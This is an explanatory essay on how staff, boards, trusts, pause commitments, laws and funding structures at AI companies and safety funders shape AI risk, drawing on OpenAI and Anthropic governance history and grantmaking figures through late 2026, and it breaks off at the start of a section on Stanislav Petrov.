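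A shuttle crash was a disaster for NASA as well as for the crew, so the agency had strong reasons of its own to prevent one. A company's interests may match the public's less closely than NASA's did. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, points out that because a company can't lose more than everything it has, human extinction is financially no worse for it than bankruptcy.

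Suppose a company has to choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world, with no effect otherwise, and the certain loss of 20% of its market. If it followed only its financial interests, it would take the gamble, because a 10% chance of losing everything is a smaller expected loss than a certain loss of 20%. Nearly all of its employees would rather lose the market share. The post describes several ways the company could still take the gamble without anyone planning it.

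Hiring can select for people who underestimate the risk. Say the true risk is 10%, and five equally good candidates estimate it at 1%, 5%, 10%, 14% and 20%. Their average is correct. But if only the two with estimates below 6% are willing to take the job, the average inside the company is 3%. Both new employees are sincere, and when they compare notes, they roughly agree. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic people end up making the decision.

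An employee may also see no point in refusing to do something dangerous, because the company can find someone else who will, and the employee would lose their job without preventing it. Everyone may reason this way even if they all oppose the plan. The post still recommends refusing, because the company loses time and skill when it has to replace someone.

A company can also divide knowledge so that nobody recognises the danger. If seeing the risk requires three facts, and three teams that rarely talk each know one of them, no team has a reason to object. Vaughan found something similar at NASA.

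A commenter who works at OpenAI confirmed part of this, saying that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join the company and others leave because of the stress. Promotions and resources go to obviously useful work, so alignment research does much better if it improves a product or prevents an embarrassing failure. But the commenter doubted that deliberate secrecy between teams explained much, and said that hardly anyone had lost a job for caring about extinction. The commenter thought the vast majority of staff didn't take the danger seriously.

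The commenter also said that OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year. At that rate, at least half of the staff have been there for less than a year. New arrivals bring habits from their old employers, and the commenter described small groups of people from Google and Amazon forming inside the company. The high-reliability researchers stress continuity and long training, which a company growing this fast can hardly provide.

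Another reader thought a different mechanism was at least as important. Employees may accept a risky plan because they think a more reckless rival would gain if their company failed. People at several rival companies believe this, and they can't all be working for the most responsible one.

The post doesn't try to measure any of these effects, and its author accepts that a company's overall influence could even make its staff more cautious. It does explain why having decent staff is a poor reason to trust a company. Many AI companies have tried to solve the problem with formal safeguards, which should work even when the staff are optimistic or afraid to speak up.

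### OpenAI's board and safety teams

OpenAI's original safeguard was a nonprofit board that controlled the business. Its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, and they could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. According to a 2024 TIME article on how AI companies govern themselves, OpenAI's main investor Microsoft, several venture capitalists and the company's staff pressed for his return. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left.

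An independent review later concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The affair therefore doesn't show what would happen to a board that stopped a dangerous model. Such a board might do better, because a delay to one product is a much smaller sacrifice for staff and investors than the loss of a popular leader. But the directors had used their most basic power, and it failed because they couldn't run the company without the people who opposed them.

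Two of the former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, concluded that companies can't regulate themselves. They wrote that without outside oversight, self-regulation "will end up unenforceable" under pressure from enormous profits, and they called on governments to step in.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much cleverer than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured, spread over four years. Ten months later the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the work, that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never supplied the promised share.

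Leike said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman accepted that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work into the rest of its research.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise exactly, the promised amount would soon have been much less than 20% of its computing power, because the 20% applied to the computing power of July 2023. If the company's total doubled every year, the same amount would be only 2.5% of the total after three years. Nobody outside could check the figure, because OpenAI didn't publish how much computing power it had or how it allocated that power.

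In October 2024 OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for highly capable AI. In February 2026 it closed Mission Alignment, a small team whose job was to help staff and the public understand the company's mission. OpenAI called this closure a routine reorganisation and moved the members to other teams.

A safety team's work can continue after the team is closed. Its researchers may notice problems earlier if they work among the people who train the models than if they work in a separate department. But a named team has a budget that others can ask about and a leader whose departure makes news. The experiment with AI coders gives some support for keeping a named team, because naming a safety lead helped, while telling every coder to take responsibility did not reliably help.

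In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the corporation and can appoint and remove every director. In an agreement with California's attorney general, OpenAI gave the foundation's safety committee the power to halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

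This was a better outcome than many critics had feared. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that earlier proposals would have left the nonprofit mostly making grants, with little real control of the business. She still worries that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly addressed this overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

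Day to day, a group of OpenAI staff assesses each model, and then Altman or someone he names decides whether it is safe enough to release. To stop a release, the committee would have to overrule that decision. As Aprill points out, OpenAI doesn't have to publish much about how it governs itself, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the committee has ever come close to overruling such a decision.

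### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI, and they wanted a structure that would survive a crisis better than OpenAI's. In November 2023, worried investors asked whether a crisis like OpenAI's could happen at Anthropic, and its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it couldn't.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Israel told TIME that this gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". Shareholders would find it hard to sue directors for putting safety before profit, but the public cannot sue them for putting profit first. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives this gap as the reason for adding the trust as a second safeguard. The trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. They choose their own successors and elect four of the company's seven directors.

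Anthropic's trust can't dismiss the chief executive or any other employee, a spokesperson confirmed to TheWrap in 2023 (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). It would have to elect directors willing to do so, and at least four of the seven on a full board would have to agree. This makes a sudden crisis less likely than at OpenAI, but it also makes the trust's power slower to use in an emergency. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had advised Anthropic on the trust, thought that something like the Altman affair could still happen there.

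The trust has also gone more than four months without its majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that one of the trust's four seats had been vacant since May and was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest, so the trust's directors couldn't outvote the others on most questions.

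Anthropic began selling shares to the public on 19 November 2026. The trust kept its four board seats, but the founders gained control of the other three, which ordinary shareholders and large investors had previously filled. The founders have a single special share that always carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of these three directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Each founder has one vote on how to use the share and a majority usually decides, so Amodei doesn't control it alone.

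The arrangement can end if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. After another 450 days, the company would take back the special share and ordinary shareholders would elect the three directors, while the trust would keep its own seats. By then, directors would serve staggered three-year terms, which KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes as a traditional defence against hostile takeovers, because a buyer can't replace the whole board at once.

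Anthropic justifies its founders' control of the company by saying they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The company also warns investors that its decisions may reduce the value of their shares. Founder control should protect the company from shareholders who want faster growth, but it does much less to protect the public from mistakes by the founders, who have their own reasons for wanting to stay ahead of rivals.

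Critics mainly complain that the people under supervision have too much control over their supervisor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust still looks like a body for general good governance rather than for AI safety. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that the system is a gamble on the character of five people, and that the founders helped choose the first trustees. Frazier found nothing in the filing that requires executives to ask the board before they release a dangerous model.

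The power to overrule the trust is probably not new. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reported that an earlier version of the company's charter already allowed a sufficiently large vote to change the trust's terms. The charter that Anthropic amended in September 2026 gave shareholders no way to do this without the trust's consent, but loops presumed that the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published, did. If Mowshowitz is right, the listing mainly shifted this power from investors towards the founders and staff.

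No public dispute between the trust and the founders has tested any of this, so nobody knows whether the trust would win a real disagreement. It remained in place through the largest sale of shares in history, which is some evidence that Anthropic wants to keep it.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's most famous safeguard was its responsible scaling policy, a written rule first published in September 2023, when the company was worth about $4 billion. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes the policy's central commitment, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of stronger models if the company's safeguards fell behind. People compared the policy to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. A critic says that Anthropic employees mentioned the mast to him more than a dozen times.

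In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a third version that dropped the commitment. The company now promises to delay development only if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. In exchange, it promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors continued.

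Kaplan's argument has some force, because a company that pauses alone can't gain the world more time than its own lead. But this was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and already had rivals. Such a promise is meant to hold even when the company later wants to drop it. Anthropic's board, however, could always change the policy after consulting the trust.

Anthropic's loosening has something in common with NASA's handling of the O-rings. In both cases, each decision seemed reasonable to well-informed people, and the limit moved when the organisation reached it. Anthropic did better in one respect, because it announced its change and gave reasons, so outsiders could object. NASA's standard slipped flight by flight without anyone deciding to lower it.

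Anthropic has also shown some restraint without the rule. According to Mowshowitz, its October filing showed that it would let evaluators work inside the company but would not slow down at the frontier on its own. Yet on 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced the six-week delay to the next model. By one estimate, this postponed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Without the promise, restraint depends on the judgement of whoever leads the company, and a future chief executive could judge differently without breaking any commitment.

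### When staff act together

The most effective use of staff power at an AI company reversed a decision by the board responsible for its safety aims. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman returned.

The staff's threat to leave was easy to believe because Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone who wanted to follow Altman, so leaving would have cost them little. Most staff also had a financial reason to sign, because they held valuable shares that the crisis could have made worthless. Nobody risked standing alone by signing, since nine in ten of their colleagues signed too.

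Employees who want more caution have had none of these advantages. The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* had more than 1,100 signatures when it appeared and more than 1,300 by September. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing down automated AI development. According to the Mint column in March, four leading companies had more than 11,000 employees, so the signatories were probably no more than about one in eight of the staff. The policy they wanted might cost their employers money, and they didn't threaten to leave.

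The letter helped bring about only limited pauses in training. A threat to resign would have put more pressure on the companies, but each person would have had to trust the others to go through with it. A pledge that takes effect only after, say, 300 people at one company have signed could get around this problem. Nobody would have to go first, and the company would find 300 people much harder to replace than one.

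A single resignation works mainly by informing people outside the organisation. Leike's statement drew a public admission from Altman but didn't bring the Superalignment team back, and Leike joined Anthropic the same month. Publicity has worked better when the problem was easy to fix. After reporters revealed in May 2024 that OpenAI was using departing employees' shares to keep them silent, the company dropped the practice within days. Coxon's resignation in 2026 drew a much bigger response than earlier ones, but colleagues who stayed helped.

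Staff can therefore have great influence over a company, but they won't always use it to promote safety. If the commenter at OpenAI is right that most employees there don't take extinction seriously, giving them more power might well speed the company up. The effect would depend on whom the company had hired, which is another reason hiring matters so much. Anthropic's employees may have more formal influence, since the listing gave them a special class of shares with votes on limited matters. If Mowshowitz's reading is correct, they could one day help defend the trust by refusing to join the founders against it.

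### Duties from outside

OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of the business in 2025 partly because the company needed approval from two state attorneys general. The safeguards that failed had no similar requirement for outside approval.

| Safeguard | Who could undo it | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI board's power to dismiss its chief executive | staff and investors, by threatening to leave | gave way within five days in 2023 |
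| OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power | its own managers | gave way by 2024 |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | its own board | gave way in February 2026 |
| OpenAI nonprofit's control of the business | the company, if state attorneys general didn't object | held in 2025 |
| Anthropic trust's right to elect most directors | probably the founders and employees together | survived the listing, but untested in a dispute |
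| OpenAI safety committee's power to halt a release | the foundation's board, within its agreement with California | untested, as far as outsiders can tell |

A safeguard seems to last longer when somebody outside the company must agree to any change to it. There are too few cases to be confident of this, and they differ in other ways. The attorneys general only had to prevent a change in legal structure, whereas a promise to pause may require a company to give up billions of dollars while its rivals carry on.

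A law can bind all the rivals at once. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $16.8 billion. The law also lets a company loosen its framework as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons, so the law would have allowed Anthropic to drop its promise to pause.

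The newest duties are voluntary and come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

The agreement could make the most difference at the companies that have done the least about safety. The 2025 headcount found no safety staff at xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Where the level of risk depends on the most careless developer, a first safety team at xAI could reduce risk more than another hundred people at Anthropic. But a company can meet the commitment with a team that has no power to stop anything, and managers can easily dissolve a team later, as happened at OpenAI.

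Auditors are somewhat independent and can compare what a company says with what it does. They would have been useful in 2023, when nobody outside OpenAI could check the promise of computing power. However, each company will choose and pay its own auditor, who may be reluctant to risk losing a large client. Sagan's work suggests that safety staff inside the company may also check less carefully because they expect the auditor to catch what they miss.

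The audits' effect will depend largely on what the auditors have to look for. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place.

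## How do funding structures change what people can achieve?

Researchers depend on their funders, so the terms of a grant affect what they dare to try. Someone whose money runs out in a year has good reason to avoid a question that might take five years or lead nowhere. In theory, a funder could get bolder work from the same people by giving them longer grants.

### Patient money

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammals, had almost no chance of working. The NIH awarded the grant and advised Capecchi to drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, and shared a Nobel Prize for the result in 2007. He later wrote that his funding would have ended abruptly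 if the project had failed.

In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso asked whether scientists would pursue risky research more often if the consequences of failure were milder. They compared NIH grants with appointments at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private nonprofit that funds "people, not projects". The institute usually appointed scientists for five years and let them change direction whenever they liked. When an appointment came up for renewal, reviewers looked at the scientist's five best papers. Scientists whose appointments weren't renewed got two more years of funding while they looked for other support.

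The first review was lenient in practice. The institute dropped 15.5% of its scientists at the first review and 28% of the rest at the second, and a scientist's publications clearly affected the decision only at the second.

The economists compared 73 Hughes investigators appointed from 1993 to 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still needed NIH grants. To make sure they were comparing scientists who might have received the same appointment, they estimated each person's chance of a Hughes appointment from career stage, type of laboratory, past funding and highly cited papers. They dropped four Hughes investigators whose records had no match among the prize winners, and 45 prize winners with almost no chance of selection. In the main comparison, they gave more weight to the remaining prize winners who more closely resembled Hughes investigators, and measured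 how each group's output changed after the appointments.

| Papers after the appointment | Hughes investigators, compared with similar prize winners |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers in the top 5% by citations | 55% more |
| Papers in the top 1% by citations | 96% more |
| "Flops", cited less than anything the scientist had published before | 35% more |

The two groups did about equally well for the first three years, and the Hughes investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. They also moved further from their old topics.

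Azoulay and colleagues treat the flops as a sign of risk-taking, since a panel that had only picked the best scientists should not have ended up with more failures. But 35% more flops is about what we would expect from people who publish 39% more papers. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different calculations, but it weakens the argument. The increase in hits is more impressive because hits grew much faster than the total number of papers. That could reflect bolder research, or a panel that was good at spotting people about to do their best work.

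Nintil, a blog about science and technology, argues for the second explanation. Before their appointments, the Hughes investigators had more than twice as many papers in the top 1% as the prize winners. The statistical model explains only 16% of the variation in who got an appointment, and the panel had information about the candidates that the model didn't include. Two groups of investors could have the same five-year record, one through skill and the other through luck. They would look identical at selection, but only the skilled group would continue to do well. A simpler calculation, without the weighting for similarity, gives a 43% gain in top papers instead of 96%.

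Azoulay and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out. They also found that the Hughes investigators, who had more money, published no more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants.

The NIH's version of the idea, the Director's Pioneer Award, has a similar record. Nintil describes an evaluation of 35 winners from 2004 to 2006. Experts rated their work well above that of comparable scientists with ordinary grants, but the same money spent on ordinary grants would have produced about twice as many papers. And 80% of the unsuccessful applicants pursued their idea at least partly anyway, so the award made less difference than the winners' achievements suggest.

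Long, forgiving grants look like a reasonable bet where one great result matters more than many ordinary ones, as in the search for a reliable way to detect deception in AI models. But the gains from such grants took four or five years to appear, so a funder who expects dangerous AI systems within three years may do better to fund work that is already going well.

### Who does well in a competition

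Scientists can also get money without competing for it. Japanese universities have traditionally given each professor's group a small research allowance, often around $25,000 a year, to spend as it likes. This is called block funding. In *Funding model and creativity in science*, Wang, Lee and Walsh (2018) studied 1,399 projects, comparing those that relied on such allowances with those that drew at least a quarter of their money from outside, mostly through competitive grants. They counted a paper as novel if it cited unusual combinations of journals.

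The competitively funded papers were more novel on average than the block-funded ones, although critics of competitive grants would expect them to be safe and conventional. Among assistant professors and women, the block-funded papers were more novel. The result for women is uncertain because they led only 5% of the papers.

Reviewers may reject strange ideas from people without a reputation, or a competitive grant may make such people stick to what they promised. Wang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by checking whether each project had gone to plan. If it had, the grant probably hadn't changed the research much. Junior researchers were at a disadvantage either way, but more so in projects that had changed course, so both explanations may be partly right. Wang and colleagues admit this test is imperfect.

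According to *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025), a 2022 study by Veugelers and colleagues found that the European Research Council's selection process penalised risky research. Early-career scientists who won a grant then took more risks than unsuccessful applicants, but senior winners did not. So a junior researcher with an odd idea may do well with a grant, but the difficulty is getting the idea past the panel.

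The best form of funding also depends on what the funder wants. *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues) compared outside grants with the US National Institutes of Health's (NIH's) own laboratories, whose senior scientists face a review about every four years instead of applying for grants. Outside grants produced more papers and citations per dollar. When the study allowed for differences between the projects, the NIH's own laboratories produced more work that later clinical research cited. This may be because the NIH can hire people whose interests fit its aims, though the study didn't test this. A funder of safety research wants safer technology rather than papers, so a laboratory with a clear purpose may be worth more than its publication record suggests.

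### Who pays for AI safety

Charitable funders gave about $550 million to AI safety in 2025 and were likely to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, according to one mid-2026 tally of public data. Both totals are rough, and they include some money twice because funders sometimes give through each other.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | its specialist staff |
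| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | wealthy donors and the staff who advise them |
| OpenAI Foundation | nothing | $250 million | a small team under an OpenAI co-founder |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | its staff |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | a panel of recommenders and the donor |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | individuals with their own budgets |

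Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provided over 70% of the total in 2025 and a little over half in 2026. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives narrower figures, covering only technical safety, security and bringing people into the field. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to these areas in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its grants for preventing biological catastrophes also grew, from $65 million in 2025 to more than $150 million in part of 2026.

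The foundation's staff find most of their grants through their own research rather than through applications. They have also begun looking for gaps in the field and recruiting people to start organisations that would fill them. As *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains, this takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications, and the foundation closed an open call for proposals to make room for it. A researcher with a good idea that doesn't fit the staff's plans may therefore have to look elsewhere. The foundation also won't support some kinds of project because of its public position.

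The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Several recommenders each estimate how useful the first dollars to an applicant would be, and how quickly the benefit would fall as the applicant received more. Software combines the estimates into a proposed set of grants. The method favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable. The fund is slow to decide. Groups that applied between April and July 2026 had to wait for an answer until some time between September and November. Lightcone Commons, a new fund that uses the same method, aimed to finish its first round in two months and planned to run four rounds a year.

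Manifund is even faster and can pay within days. It relies on regranting, in which a donor gives several people a budget each and lets them choose grants independently. Manifund publishes every decision. Its 234 grants in 2025 averaged about $26,000, compared with about $1.8 million for Coefficient Giving's. The smaller amount might pay for a few months of one person's time. Someone with no track record can more easily ask for that much, and the donor loses much less if the grant is a mistake.

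Government funders usually require a formal application and expert review. The NIH takes at least three months to assess a proposal, while the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's renewal reviews took six weeks. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, with about £15 million for outside researchers working on AI safety. Some of that money came from charities and companies, including Anthropic, so even a government programme may not be independent of the AI industry.

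AI companies pay their own safety staff directly, so the staff don't have to apply for funding, but managers can move the money or the people at any time. The companies don't publish what they spend on safety. If each of the 373 safety staff that Glass.ai counted at the four companies in March cost $1 million a year, including computing, the total would be about $370 million a year. That is only a guess, but it suggests that in 2026 charities became a much larger source of money for safety work than the leading companies.

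### A few dozen grantmakers

A count in early 2026 found only 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world. If 45 people distribute $1.8 billion a year, each is responsible for $40 million on average.

A grantmaker responsible for $40 million a year would make about 23 grants at Coefficient Giving's average grant size in 2025. That leaves roughly ten working days per grant, including time to find the project, talk to the applicants, write up the decision and check the results later. With 2025's total of $550 million, the same 45 people would have had more than six weeks for each grant. Grantmakers can also make fewer, larger grants, but this favours organisations that are already big enough to spend the money.

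A broader count that includes the funders' other AI safety staff comes to about 110 people, or $16 million per person. The amount per person also varies between funders. The OpenAI Foundation had only two people for an expected $250 million.

Spending less time on each grant does not always lead to worse decisions. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research on the NIH which found that the gap between winning and losing scores was often too small for reviewers to detect reliably. Baig and colleagues found that experienced researchers agreed little better than chance on pairs of AI safety proposals before discussing them. Another week spent on two similar proposals may therefore achieve little. A grantmaker could achieve far more by using that week to find someone to run a project that nobody has proposed, or to discover that an organisation is badly managed.

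Funders are hiring, but they started with few staff. Longview went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled. People disagree about how much experience grantmakers need. 80,000 Hours recommends becoming an expert in a field first, whereas some of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers joined soon after graduate school and say that junior staff can be useful immediately. Critics complain that people who fund policy work have rarely done any. One grantmaker replied that campaigners seldom find out which of their efforts worked, so they learn less from experience than one might think. This is a fair point about policy, but not about running an organisation, where mistakes with staff or money soon become obvious.

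Senior people who could work well at a funder are also needed as research managers and heads of operations, and few people can fill those roles. A funder that hires one may therefore leave a gap in an organisation it wants to support.

### Fortunes made from AI

Much more money may be coming. Anthropic's seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the company's IPO price, according to KSL. The pledge isn't legally binding. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which would be worth another $75 billion at the company's $1.5 trillion valuation. When employees give shares to charity, Anthropic adds shares of its own.

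Most of this money isn't available yet. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the price could fall before then. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe". The donors also have other interests, such as global health and animal welfare, and at least one of the founders plans to contribute to a savings programme for American children.

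Even a small part of the pledged money would make a large difference to AI safety. If the founders gave away 5% of it each year, and a fifth of that went to AI safety, the field would gain $1.1 billion a year. If each grantmaker handled $40 million a year, the field would need 28 grantmakers in addition to the 45 assumed above.

The OpenAI Foundation is in a similar position because of its large stake in OpenAI. It planned to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026, and had granted $130 million by the summer. The $250 million in the table is an estimate of how much of the $1 billion would go to what the foundation calls AI resilience, which includes cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as catastrophic risk.

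### One more donor or one more worker

All this money changes what a newcomer can best contribute. Suppose the field's results depend on its money, $F$, and its number of suitable people, $N$, and that neither is any use without the other. A simple formula with this property is

$$V = \sqrt{F \times N}$$

If $F$ rises from $550 million to $1.8 billion while $N$ stays the same, an extra dollar achieves 55% of what it did before, and an extra person achieves 1.8 times as much. If the number of people also doubles, an extra dollar achieves 78% of what it did before, and an extra person 1.3 times as much. The formula is only an illustration, but any model in which money and people each make the other more productive would show changes in the same direction.

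Global health funders have made a similar adjustment. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) reports that GiveWell and Coefficient Giving now accept less cost-effective grants. GiveWell, which recommends health and poverty charities, lowered its threshold from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times, and Coefficient Giving lowered its own from 2,000 times a different benchmark to 1,000 times. By its own estimate, the least effective grant Coefficient Giving will make now does half as much good per dollar as before. A small donor who funds the same kind of work also achieves about half as much.

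This weakens the case for earning to give, at least for AI safety. Someone who donates $100,000 a year adds one part in 18,000 to the 2026 total. A grantmaker who directs $40 million 1% more effectively than the runner-up would have adds the equivalent of $400,000. But that advantage disappears if the runner-up would have done the job equally well. Someone who is one of seven equally good applicants for a research job might still do more as a donor, because their donations would not displace anyone.

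Money can also fail to help even the best people. The Future of Humanity Institute, for example, had a large unspent grant but couldn't hire. In such a case, the field needs someone who can negotiate with the host institution or set up a new organisation much more than it needs another donor or researcher.

Small donors still have some advantages. They can support a group that Coefficient Giving avoids, or one that has to stay independent of large funders. They can also pay for a group's first few months of work, which gives a bigger funder something to judge. US law limits how much one person can give directly to a political candidate, so a billionaire can't replace a thousand ordinary donors in giving to a candidate. But if a small donor supports an organisation that a large funder would have paid for anyway, the large funder may give less, which is called crowding out.

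### When most of the money comes from a few people

In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund to support work on catastrophic risks and other long-term problems. It planned to give at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. By September it had promised about $160 million. FTX collapsed in November, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its grants. Lawyers for the bankrupt company later tried to recover money from charities the fund had already paid.

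The recipients' own work had nothing to do with the collapse. An organisation with a single funder can do everything right and still have to close. If that funder has a 5% chance of failing each year, the chance that it fails within five years is

$$1 - 0.95^5 = 23\%$$

If an organisation has four equal funders that fail independently, it would usually lose only a quarter of its income at a time. In AI safety, funders may not fail independently. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders hold most of their wealth in AI companies. Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, though Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit from it. A crash in AI shares could hurt all these funders at once.

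If a campaign to slow AI down succeeds, AI shares may fall, and donors who hold those shares will have less to give to the campaign. A donor can reduce this risk by selling shares early and paying several years of a grant in advance. The recipient can then plan ahead, with some of the freedom of a Hughes investigator.

Selling shares also helps with conflicts of interest. An evaluator whose largest donor holds Anthropic shares may hesitate to publish a result that would lower the share price, even if the donor never mentions it. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but a gift from a company's founder could create some of the same pressure. The pressure is weaker if the donor has sold the shares and has no say over the results. A company's own fund is harder to separate from the company, so it seems a poor source of money for anyone who evaluates that company's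 models.

Researchers may also avoid criticising the people who fund them or the ideas those people favour. This is hard to measure because someone who keeps quiet to protect a grant leaves no evidence.

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) is the critique people most often have in mind here, but it mainly criticises a set of ideas. Cremer and Kemp argue that the study of human extinction relies too heavily on what they call the techno-utopian approach, which values a vast, technologically advanced future and counts failing to reach it as a catastrophe. They argue that because few people hold this view, it is risky to use it to decide which dangers matter and what governments should do about them. They call for a more diverse field and more democratic ways of choosing policies.

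Funding is a smaller part of Cremer and Kemp's argument. They point out that billionaires and millionaires provide a disproportionate share of the field's money and often hold advisory positions, and that the approach seems to appeal to important funders. They don't show that any donor changed a researcher's conclusions. The ideas may also have come first and attracted donors who already agreed with them. Cremer and Kemp wrote the paper while working at Oxford and Cambridge institutes with some of the same donors, so public criticism was at least possible. But the sums have since grown. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million in total for risks from AI, much less than it committed in August 2026 alone.

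A shared blind spot could do harm even if everyone felt free to speak. If each funder has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, a field with one funder loses 30% of its good projects. With three funders who judge independently, it loses only 2.7%, because a project needs just one of them to accept it. But a harmful project also needs only one, which is the unilateralist's curse again. More funders therefore help when a bad project would only waste money, but are dangerous when it could, for instance, release instructions for making a pathogen.

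Concentrated giving has other merits. A funder with 70 staff can learn who is already working on a problem, spot important work that nobody is doing, and promise a founder enough money to leave a secure job. Ten smaller funders might each wait for the others to act, or fund the same work twice. Few other donors could have made a commitment as large as Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant to the Future of Humanity Institute.

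These merits matter most for large or dangerous projects, and much less for critics, independent evaluators and people with unusual ideas, who often need only small sums. Manifund's 2025 budget was 1.5% of Coefficient Giving's. Having a few funders with different views would therefore cost the field very little, even if most of the money still came from one funder.

Anthropic's employees could provide some of that variety from 2027, because several thousand people choosing their own causes would be a very different source of money from one foundation. But most of them have full-time jobs and little experience of giving, and charities are already courting the advisers who help such donors decide. If the employees all consult the same few advisers, their donations will bring hardly any new opinions to the field.

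## Have small groups or single people lowered large risks before?

AI safety is too young to show whether the right people, with good employers and enough money, can prevent a catastrophe. Nuclear weapons, smallpox and damage to the ozone layer have longer histories, and admirers give a few people much of the credit for reducing each danger. How much credit they deserve depends on whether others would have done the same work and on what everyone else contributed.

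### Petrov and Arkhipov

One night in September 1983, Soviet satellites seemed to detect an American missile launch, and then several more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at a command centre near Moscow, had learned in training that a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles. According to Russia Matters, ground-based radar showed nothing. Petrov told his commanders it was a false alarm, though he wasn't certain. A satellite had in fact registered sunlight on clouds as launches.

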